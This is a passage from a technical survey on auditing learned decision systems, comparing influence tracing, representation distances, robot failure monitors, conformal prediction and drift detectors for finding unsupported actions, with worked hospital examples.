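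The critic's own estimates fit the idea that it was selecting errors, but they also fit the idea that it had found better actions. The actions with the highest estimates averaged 0.033, compared with 0.013 for the logged actions. The lowest estimate among them, 0.0297, was close to the highest for any logged action, 0.0305. These figures do not include the rewards the actions would have earned, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

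Simulated robots give more direct evidence, because the reward each rule earns can be measured. Hossain and colleagues took actors trained to imitate logged movements and shifted each action a step in the direction that raised its estimated value. The average return fell from 1,507 to 438, with declines in 11 of 12 combinations of data set and goal. They explain that the critic, the model that estimates these values, was reliable near the logged actions, but following its estimates could push actions outside the data, after which some runs ended early. A similar step using a critic trained to give unseen actions low values reduced the average only to 1,356. Overestimated values for actions outside the data therefore probably caused most of the drop, although the two critics differed in other ways.

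### Tracing a policy's estimated value

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, use influence to check whether logged data can show how well a new treatment policy would work. Their unit is the transition, a record of a patient's condition $x_i$, the treatment $a_i$, the reward $r_i$ and the patient's next condition $x_i'$. They estimate the value of a condition and treatment by averaging over the $N$ similar records with the same treatment:

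$$\hat q(x,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{near}\ (x,a)} \big[r_i + \gamma\,\hat q(x_i',\pi(x_i'))\big].$$

The second term is the estimated value of what the new policy $\pi$ would do next. Averaging over the patients' starting conditions gives the policy's overall value $\hat v$. The influence of transition $j$ is the relative change in that value after deleting $j$, $|\hat v_{-j}-\hat v|/|\hat v|$. For this estimator, they derive exact formulas for the change, so they need not refit the model for every transition.

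Doctors review transitions whose influence exceeds a threshold, which was 5 per cent in the experiments. If no transition exceeds it, the estimate appears reliable, though Gottesman and colleagues warn that it could still fail in other ways. If an influential transition leads to a condition where the log contains no similar example of the new policy's choice, they conclude without a doctor's review that the log cannot be used to evaluate the policy.

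That last rule tests for unsupported actions and can catch the error in which a well-documented treatment gets its value from an untried one. The error can be large because the estimator assigns zero to any choice without similar records. Rewards in the hospital data run from −1 to 0, so zero is the best possible value and missing records can make a policy look better.

However, the rule can miss unsupported actions. An untried action has no record to delete, so influence can only flag a transition that leads up to it, and only if that transition matters to the policy's overall value. In a simulated navigation task, transitions with few neighbours had high influence if they led to rewards, but very little if they did not.

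The method also averages influence only over starting records in which the doctor's treatment matches the new policy's choice. Suppose a log has one decision per patient, and no patient over 80 received drug B. If the new policy recommends drug B to everyone over 80, the calculation would exclude all of those patients, and the method would not flag the lack of data.

Gottesman and colleagues tested the method on simulated cancer patients. The policy was to give chemotherapy for 15 months and then stop, but the simulated doctors sometimes departed from it at random.

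| Simulated data | Error in the policy's estimated value | What the method found |
|---|---|---|
| Many records | Below 1% | No influential transitions |
| Fewer records | 38% | An influential sequence leading to an action without precedent |
| Mildly random responses | 8% | Influential but typical transitions |
| Extreme outliers | 23% | Influential and atypical transitions |

In the last two cases, a doctor would have to tell the typical transitions from the atypical ones. Only the second case involves missing precedents, and one success is not enough to estimate how often the rule would detect them or raise a false alarm.

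They also examined intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The data for evaluating the policy contained 6,863 transitions from 346 patients, with 16 possible combinations of fluids and drugs. An intensive-care doctor reviewed the six transitions that the method flagged. One, which changed the policy's estimated value by 29 per cent, showed a sudden, untreated drop in blood pressure that the doctor judged to be a measurement error or a brief, unimportant episode. Another apparently had the wrong time on a treatment record. After the researchers corrected each problem, the method no longer flagged that transition.

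This is good evidence that influence can find faulty records that affect a policy's estimated value. It provides little evidence about unsupported actions, because the policy in this test recommended the most common treatment among each patient's 50 nearest neighbours, so its recommendations nearly always had precedents.

### Influence while a system learns or imitates

In online reinforcement learning, the system collects new data while it learns, so a record changes both the policy and the data the policy later collects. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid tracing this whole chain by measuring influence within a single round of training. They use a version of TracIn, which adds up gradient products over the training steps. It can trace influence on the log-probability of an action, $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, or on a measure of how well the policy performs.

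Hu and colleagues found that the records most harmful to performance had inaccurate advantage estimates. An advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same situation. In a small grid world, they estimated the advantages more accurately by running the policy many times from the same starting points. The original estimates had the wrong sign in many of the harmful records, so training encouraged a poor action or discouraged a good one.

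They also followed how a simulated driver learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were those where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, largely regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from similar traffic situations. Near the end, most influences were close to zero and dominated by noise.

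An auditor therefore cannot treat a weak trace in a fully trained system as evidence that an action lacks support, because influence can shrink once learning has finished. The early records illustrate a different risk, that a policy can become more likely to take an action because it worked in a different situation. A trace that lists only dissimilar situations could reveal this, but Hu and colleagues use their scores to diagnose and improve training, not to detect unsupported actions. Such actions are also less of a problem in their setting, because the system collects each round's data with its current policy and so keeps trying the actions that policy is most likely to take.

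Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, applies influence functions to robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. The method, CUPID, traces a robot's successes and failures in use to the demonstrations that contributed to them, so that better training data can be chosen. In the experiments, Agia uses it to remove or select demonstrations when their quality is mixed, to look for strategies that hold up better in use, and to try to break misleading associations in the data.

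CUPID identifies demonstrations that help or harm the robot's performance, which is a different task from recognising a movement that no demonstration supports. A robot can fail because of a bad demonstration, which influence tracing may find, or because no demonstration covered the situation. In the second case, some demonstration would still rank first, and the auditor would need a separate measure of how closely it matched the situation.

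### Monitoring robots as they act

A robot monitor has to raise an alarm before a task fails, so researchers usually prefer scores they can compute while the robot moves. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain. FIPER needs a small set of successful runs, but not the original training data or examples of failure.

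FIPER uses two additional networks to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. Both receive the robot's internal representation of the observation. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's output on observations from the successful runs. Their outputs differ more on unfamiliar observations, and the squared difference is the novelty score.

FIPER measures uncertainty about actions by sampling many plans from the robot's policy. It divides the range of each movement into bins and calculates the entropy, which is higher when the plans spread evenly over more bins. Variance would be misleading because it can be higher when the robot has two clear options than when it has no clear plan. For example, if half the plans steer left at −1 and half steer right at +1, the variance is 1, but the entropy is only 0.69 because the plans fill just two bins. If the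 plans are instead spread evenly between −1 and +1 and fill, say, eight bins, the variance is 0.33 and the entropy is 2.08.

Römer and colleagues add up each score over recent moments, because robots often recover from a brief disturbance. They tested FIPER on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope and pushing a chair. They changed some objects or starting positions to make the situations unfamiliar. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. The last column shows when the alarm came, as a fraction of the longest allowed run.

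| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar observations only | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Action entropy only | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| FIPER, both required | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| STAC | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Likelihood of observations (logpZO) | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Requiring both signals, novelty and action entropy, improved average accuracy but delayed the alarm. The accuracy gain varied between tasks. For pushing a chair, each signal alone reached 0.80, and the two together reached 0.96. For pushing a T-shaped object, adding novelty to action entropy left accuracy at 0.71. On block stacking, a simple distance to clusters of familiar observations was slightly more accurate than FIPER (0.75 against 0.73).

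They also compared requiring both signals with accepting either one, using three methods to set the thresholds. The first adds a margin to the average score at each moment of the successful runs, the second uses one fixed limit, and the third sets a separate limit at each moment.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Average plus margin | 72% | 84% |
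| Both signals | Fixed | 59% | 87% |
| Both signals | Separate at each moment | 92% | 65% |
| Either signal | Average plus margin | 98% | 18% |
| Either signal | Fixed | 93% | 43% |
| Either signal | Separate at each moment | 100% | 5% |

When either signal alone could raise an alarm, the monitor caught nearly every failure but interrupted most successful runs. FIPER's main results use the third row, where it still raised an alarm in 35 per cent of successful runs. Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms in familiar situations for the other two kinds of threshold, but not for the kind used in these main results. They also chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on the same five tasks, so all the accuracies may be somewhat too high.

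FIPER targets task failure, which can happen even when an action has good support. It is also unsuitable for detecting the gap at drug B because it requires both signals. The 84-year-old patient is familiar, so her novelty score would be low and FIPER would raise no alarm whichever drug the network recommended. Accepting either signal would help only if the network's choice varied between samples, because the entropy would be zero if every sampled plan contained the same untried action.

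Agia's 2026 dissertation also describes Sentinel, a system for monitoring robots. One part, STAC, compares consecutive plans. A robot usually plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. STAC raises an alarm if they differ too much where they overlap. Another part uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. Neither part requires examples of failure.

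Römer and colleagues argue that STAC can mistake a legitimate decision for erratic behaviour, for example when a robot that could pass an obstacle on either side settles on one. In their tests, STAC's accuracy was only 0.48 on sorting blocks but 0.88 on pushing a chair. They tested STAC without the vision-language model, so the results do not apply to Sentinel as a whole. STAC would also fail to flag a robot that kept planning the same unsupported movement, because the plans would agree with each other.

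### A direct test of the two approaches

None of these studies compares an influence score with a representation score on unsupported actions. An experiment to compare them could start with simulated patients who receive drugs at random, with known probabilities. The researchers would delete every record of a patient over 80 receiving drug B, then train one network on the remaining records and another on the complete log.

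They would then use each detector to score both drugs for every test patient over 80. The training data supports drug A for these patients but not drug B. Because the same patients are scored with both drugs, any score that depends only on the input's representation would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The representation methods should therefore use separate neighbour counts or leverage for each drug.

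The network trained on the complete log is a necessary control, because a detector might score drug B as less supported only because B is rarer overall or because the network is less confident about it. A useful detector should separate the drugs much more clearly after the researchers delete the records than before. The researchers should also compare cases with similar confidence, since confidence affects the size of many influence scores.

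The test should include normalised influence scores, estimated treatment probabilities, reconstruction error and plain softmax confidence. Leaving 1, 10 or 100 records of drug B in the group would show how many records each detector needs before it classifies the drug as supported. Repeating the test with several random seeds would show whether the ranking of detectors is stable.

The kind of gap probably matters as much as its size. If the gap depends only on age and the auditor knows to check age, counting records should work almost perfectly. A harder test would remove records of drug B only for patients with an unusual combination of age, diagnosis and test results, without telling the auditor which combination. The researchers could also vary how clearly the network's representation separates these patients from others, because influence and distance may both fail when the two groups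 have similar representations.

A simulation can show the true effect of drug B, so the researchers could also check whether each detector finds all unsupported recommendations or mainly the harmful ones. In another version, the data would cover a patient's first treatment well but have a gap at the second. This would test whether a detector can identify a decision that looks ordinary but whose estimated value depends on a later, untried action.

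## How the methods are used to audit decision systems

Until someone runs that experiment, an auditor has to combine the methods according to what each does well. Distances and counts are fast enough to run on every decision. Tracing takes longer, so it makes sense to save it for the decisions they flag.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor first defines the reference cases. For the hospital, these are the logged patients, or a trusted sample if she cannot get the log. She also decides what makes two patients comparable, for example having the same diagnosis and being at most five years apart in age. She should do this before looking at any flagged decision, because otherwise she could widen the definition until a recommendation looked supported.

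Next, she sets the thresholds using supported decisions that she kept out of the reference set. The nearest neighbour of a patient in the reference set is their own record, at distance zero, so a threshold based on such patients would be too low. Ideally, the network has not trained on the held-out patients either, because it may represent patients it trained on differently from new ones.

To flag 5 per cent of supported decisions, the auditor sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the held-out scores. The true false-alarm rate will vary around 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points if she has 100 held-out decisions and 0.7 points if she has 1,000. These figures hold only while new supported decisions come from the same population as the held-out ones.

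She then checks whether the input has support, using the distance to its nearest neighbours or its leverage. For the six-year-old in a hospital for adults, the check ends here, because there are no comparable patients whose treatments she could count. If the input is familiar, she checks the action by counting the comparable patients who received the recommended drug, or by calculating leverage from the patients who received it. She should count by recorded age and diagnosis as well as by distance in the representation, in case the network barely encodes age or diagnosis. She should check softmax confidence separately, because it is better at finding likely errors than missing precedents.

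The auditor traces the flagged decisions to training cases, preferably with a normalised influence score for the margin between the chosen drug and its closest competitor. The 84-year-old patient's nearest neighbours are people her own age, who all received drug A. This shows that drug B has no precedent among them, but does not explain why the network recommended it. A trace can lead to the 50-year-olds who recovered on drug B, and a doctor can then ask whether there is reason to think the drug works the same way at 84. A trace can also expose a faulty record behind a decision, as the intensive-care doctor's review of influential transitions did.

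In the last step, a reviewer who knows the field judges whether the traced cases are comparable. The reviewer should see the strongest cases for and against the decision and the combined contribution of all the others, because a short list of similar cases can mislead. The auditor can also mix in some supported decisions without identifying them. If the reviewer rejects those as often as the flagged ones, the judgements are weak evidence of whether a decision is supported.

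### False alarms and a second detector

Suppose the hospital's network makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 (1 per cent) are unsupported. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the rest flags 90 unsupported decisions and 495 supported ones. So only 15 per cent of the 585 flagged decisions are unsupported. If only 0.1 per cent of the network's decisions were unsupported, about 2 per cent of the flagged decisions would be.

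A second detector can re-examine the 585 flagged decisions. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms 81 of the 90 unsupported decisions and about 25 of the 495 supported ones. About 77 per cent of the decisions that reach the reviewer are then unsupported, but the two detectors together miss 19 unsupported decisions, compared with 10 for the first alone. If the second detector repeats every error of the first, it confirms all 585, and the reviewer still has to check every one.

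Real detectors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Let $q$ be the rate at which each detector flags supported decisions, here 0.05, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their flags on those decisions. Both detectors then flag a fraction

$$q^2+\rho\,q(1-q)$$

of the supported decisions. The same formula with $q=0.9$ gives the fraction of unsupported decisions that both catch. The table uses the same correlation for both groups.

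| Correlation $\rho$ | Unsupported decisions that both flag | Supported decisions that both flag | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 82 | 72 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 84 | 166 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 86 | 260 | 25% |
| 1 | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors of influence and distance nearly triples the number of shared false alarms, which removes much of the benefit of using both. Whether the two methods make the same errors therefore matters as much as how accurate each one is.

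Errors in the influence and representation scores seem likely to be somewhat correlated, because both scores depend on the same network and final-layer influence includes the similarity between representations as a factor. If the network represents an 84-year-old patient much like a 50-year-old, both scores can miss the gap in the training data for drug B. Influence also depends on the action and on information from earlier layers, so some of its errors could differ.

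There seems to be no published measurement of this correlation for unsupported decisions. Keenan and colleagues tested both families on the same images, but comparing AUROCs does not show whether two detectors fail on the same cases. Schoenegger and Roth found almost no correlation between rankings from gradients and from text embeddings, but they ranked training documents, not decisions. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that choose from fixed lists of options. It cites a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that such models err on the same items as the more expensive language models that can serve as a second stage, which limits the benefit of using one after the other.

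An auditor can measure the shared false alarms by running both detectors on her held-out supported decisions. If each flags 50 of 1,000 decisions, independent detectors would both flag two or three of the same ones. If they both flag 17, the correlation is about 0.3. Measuring shared misses is harder because it requires decisions that she knows are unsupported. She could create some by deleting a group's records of one drug and retraining the network.

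Using the slower detector second also saves computation. For the smaller language model that Keenan and colleagues tested, checking the 585 flagged decisions would take about two hours, compared with 33 hours for all 10,000. But the second stage cannot recover the ten unsupported decisions that the first stage missed. These are among the 9,415 unflagged decisions, and a random sample of 300 of those would have a 27 per cent chance of including at least one.

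### Whether several experts support a decision

In the published audits closest to this procedure, researchers used old records, simulations or benchmarks instead of live decisions. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, used influence functions to infer whether experts agree when only one expert has handled each case. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, then estimate how its predicted probability $p(x)$ would change if all the cases handled by expert $h$ had slightly more weight:

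$$I_h(x)=-\frac{1}{n_h}\,\nabla p(x)^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i\in E_h}\nabla L_i.$$

Here $E_h$ is the set of that expert's $n_h$ cases, and $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. A confident prediction that depends mainly on one expert may reflect that expert's own habit rather than agreement among experts.

To measure this dependence, they sort the sizes of the experts' influences from largest, $s_1$, to smallest and calculate $\sum_j j\,s_j / \sum_j s_j$. Five experts with influences of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a value of 2, while five equal influences give 3. They infer agreement if the prediction is confident and either no expert has more than a negligible influence, or this value is high enough and most of the influence points towards the predicted decision.

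This could help the hospital's auditor interpret the gap at drug B. If many doctors' choices lead the model to predict that patients over 80 will not receive the drug, a shared rule is a plausible explanation. If one doctor treated nearly all of these patients, the gap could reflect that doctor's habit.

Extreme confidence shrinks influence scores, and a lack of comparable cases can too, as when a group has its own parameter but no training cases. Negligible influence is therefore a less reliable sign of robustness than De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest.

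A test of the method used emergency-department records and 20 simulated experts. A model trained only on recorded outcomes (hospitalisation) identified patients who needed priority with an AUROC of 0.796. Replacing the outcomes with the experts' decisions where the experts seemed to agree raised this to about 0.86, even when the experts often misjudged another group of patients. When one expert assessed 95 per cent of the women and turned all of them away, the AUROC was 0.801, so the method mostly kept that expert's bias out of the model. But when all the experts turned every woman away, the AUROC fell to 0.602, because the method detects whether experts agree, not whether they are right.

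They then used 46,544 calls made to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its risk-prediction tool. The records contained an outcome only if a call worker had ordered an investigation, so outcomes were missing for the other calls, as they are for untried drugs. A model trained to predict whether a child would be removed from home gave low priority to many families who later received services. Adding the decisions on which call workers seemed to agree improved precision for those families while largely preserving it for removals. But the evaluation could use only calls that led to an investigation, so it does not show whether the workers were right about the calls they rejected.

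### Thresholds when conditions change

Many systems act automatically when their confidence exceeds a threshold and send the remaining decisions to a person. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) audits two models that return probabilities for a list of options: Laya, whose weights are public, and Jev, a commercial model that outsiders can only query. The audit used benchmark data, mainly the kind of requests people make to a voice assistant.

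The simplest method is to choose the threshold at which accuracy on labelled cases just reaches the promised level. In Brom's tests, accuracy on new cases then fell below that level in 147 of 190 evaluations, even though the new cases came from the same population as the labelled ones. With a procedure called Learn then Test, accuracy reached the promised level in all 190. The procedure tries thresholds from strict to permissive and stops when a confidence bound on the error rate exceeds the allowed level. For example, if a threshold accepts 45 labelled decisions and all are correct, the auditor can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 5 per cent, whereas 44 correct decisions would be too few.

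The guarantee often failed on data that differed from the calibration data. A threshold that guaranteed 95 per cent accuracy for Jev in English achieved that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language and regional versions. Ordinary typing errors could also invalidate a guarantee calibrated on clean text. On newly collected items, Learn then Test was among the methods that failed in two of six cases. A hospital that sets its threshold using data from adults would have no guarantee for children.

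Confidence was also only weakly correlated with how faithful an explanation was to the model (at most 0.38 in either direction). These explanations concerned words in the input, not training cases, but the result is a reason not to assume that a confident decision has a reliable explanation.

Saeed and colleagues studied how to detect such changes while a system runs. They simulated streams of 200 familiar decisions followed by 200 changed ones, using two small language models and benchmark data. Two of their detectors added up unusual values of a score over time, one using the nearest-neighbour distance of the input text and the other using the model's top probability. A third compared how often the model chose each answer in the last 50 decisions with the usual frequencies. The table gives the share of streams in which each detector detected the change, with the smaller model first.

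| Detector | New subject matter | New mix of familiar cases | Altered options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 97%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0% | 6%, 5% |
| Top probability | 98%, 97% | 0%, 0% | 34%, 8% | 2%, 5% |
| Frequency of answers | 97%, 94% | 95%, 99% | 70%, 64% | 6%, 10% |

The distance used only the input text, so changing the available answers left it nearly unchanged. A distance between patients misses an untried drug for the same reason. In the hospital, the frequency test could show that the network had started recommending drug B much more often, but not which decisions to review. Its false-alarm rate also exceeded the 5 per cent that Saeed and colleagues aimed for, so an auditor should check a threshold on fresh data after setting it.

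Distance alone detected wrong answers at or near chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50. The full system, which also used confidence and other signals, still answered about 60 per cent of questions after the researchers removed the correct option. It is therefore hard to detect that a familiar question has no correct option by examining the question or the model's confidence.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

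Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, say 90 per cent. For each of $n$ labelled cases, the auditor calculates a score for how poorly the right answer fits the network's output. The $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest score becomes the threshold, and the set for a new case includes every answer that scores no higher. The chosen rate is guaranteed only if the labelled and new cases come from the same population.

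This guarantee can hold even when the method fails on every unsupported input. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that has memorised the cases making up 90 per cent of a population but cannot handle the rest. Its prediction sets could contain the right answer for every memorised case and for none of the others, and still meet the 90 per cent target.

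One remedy is to train a second model, the audit model, to predict whether the original network's answer is right. The audit model learns from a small labelled sample of the population that now uses the system, and its inputs can include the original network's confidence and the case's distance from that network's training data. One version of the method sets thresholds so that the target applies separately to cases that the audit model rates as reliable and unreliable.

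They tested this on synthetic data, corrupted photographs and images of possible tumours. In the tumour test, 90 per cent of the images came from the hospital that had supplied the training data and the rest from another hospital. With 200 to 2,000 labelled images, every method met the 90 per cent coverage target on average. Standard conformal prediction fell well short of the target on images that the network handled badly, while the audited versions came closer without making the prediction sets much larger.

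The improvement depends on how accurately the audit model separates reliable from unreliable cases. Suppose the truly unreliable cases make up 10 per cent of the population, and the audit model misclassifies 2 per cent of all cases. The bound that Zhou and colleagues prove then guarantees only 68 per cent coverage for the unreliable group instead of 90. The method also needs the right answers for recent cases. For drug B in patients over 80, no such answers will exist until doctors prescribe it to some of them.

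### Decisions whose value depends on later ones

A reviewer can misjudge one decision in a series by making a wrong assumption about the next. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*, examined this in trading policies trained with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning method. The policies often kept their current position when an optimal reference policy would have traded. Because the market was simulated, the researchers could calculate the value of each choice.

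One audit examined 50 trained policies in four stages. The first compared each policy with a reference that could use the whole history of the market, and 49 policies appeared to miss many good trades. The second matched the reference to the information the policy had, and the number fell to 38. The third changed a single decision and let the original policy continue. For 99.3 per cent of the supposed missed gains, weighted by size, trading turned out to be worse than holding. The fourth used the alternative rule at every step, and all 50 policies improved.

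The last two results are compatible because they concern different changes. A trade may be profitable only if the policy later closes the position at the right time, which the original policy might not do. Similarly, drug B might be the better choice in the hospital only if the doctors also adjust later treatments. A reviewer should therefore judge a recommendation by the information available when it was made, and state which later decisions she assumes.

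Zeng and colleagues also replayed historical Bitcoin prices with a simple hand-written change to the trading rule. They chose its settings using data from 2024 and tested it on data from 2025. The daily result improved by 1.35 percentage points on average, and 46 of the 50 policies did better. Lower trading costs account for the whole improvement, because earnings before costs fell slightly. A policy that never traded would have earned zero. The replay therefore shows that the change improved poor policies, but not that it made them profitable. The study tested neither influence scores nor representation distances, so it supports the logic of the review but not the choice of detector.

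### Tracing without the original model

Developers often withhold a model's weights, so outsiders cannot trace its decisions directly. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could train a substitute model on the same data and trace that instead. They used TRAK, a gradient-based attribution method. To score a trace, they retrained the original type of model on 50 random subsets of the data and measured the rank correlation between the trace's predictions and the resulting outputs, where 1 is a perfect score.

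| Original model | Substitute | Size relative to the original | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same architecture | 100% | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9 | Tiny ResNet | 1.5% | 0.212 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.099 |
| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression | 0.13% | 0.054 |
| GPT-2 | Same architecture | 100% | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 66% | 0.165 |
| GPT-2 | Small GPT-2 | 3% | 0.104 |

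It mattered more that the substitute resembled the original model in architecture than in size. Training the substitute to imitate the original's outputs made little difference, so query access to a model does not make up for not knowing its architecture. Even with an identical architecture, the correlations were only modest, so these traces are better suited to finding groups of relevant records than to justifying any one patient's rank.

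Some scores were informative even when the model had not been trained on the data. TRAK scores from randomly initialised networks predicted the effects of retraining better than chance. For GPT-2, a language model, scores from the general pre-trained version did slightly better than scores from the version fine-tuned on the texts in question (correlations of 0.182 and 0.161, respectively). An auditor could therefore look for relevant records with much less computation.

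It also limits what a successful trace can prove. A network that was not trained on the hospital's log cannot have based a recommendation on it, so its scores must reflect something else, such as similarities between records that the architecture detects. An auditor should therefore compare her trace with one from an untrained copy. If the two lists are nearly the same, the trace may still point to useful precedents, but it provides little evidence of what this network learned. A substitute could also lack a backdoor or another peculiarity of the original. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure evaluates traces for a type of model, not for one trained copy.

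All of these experiments assume full access to the training data. Without it, an auditor cannot attribute a decision to training records. If she has the model's weights and a trusted sample, she can still measure distances and the correlation of losses. With query access alone, she can use only confidence scores, provided the system returns probabilities. Anyone who controls the model or the records may also distort the attributions that an outside auditor obtains.

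### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. An auditor could not use such a summary to count comparable patients or trace a recommendation to any of them. For high-risk systems, the Act requires automatic event logs, checks for gaps in the data and, for certain decisions, an explanation to the person affected. These provisions do not require influence tracing or representation distances. The logs will help with either method only if they record the input, the chosen action and the model version.
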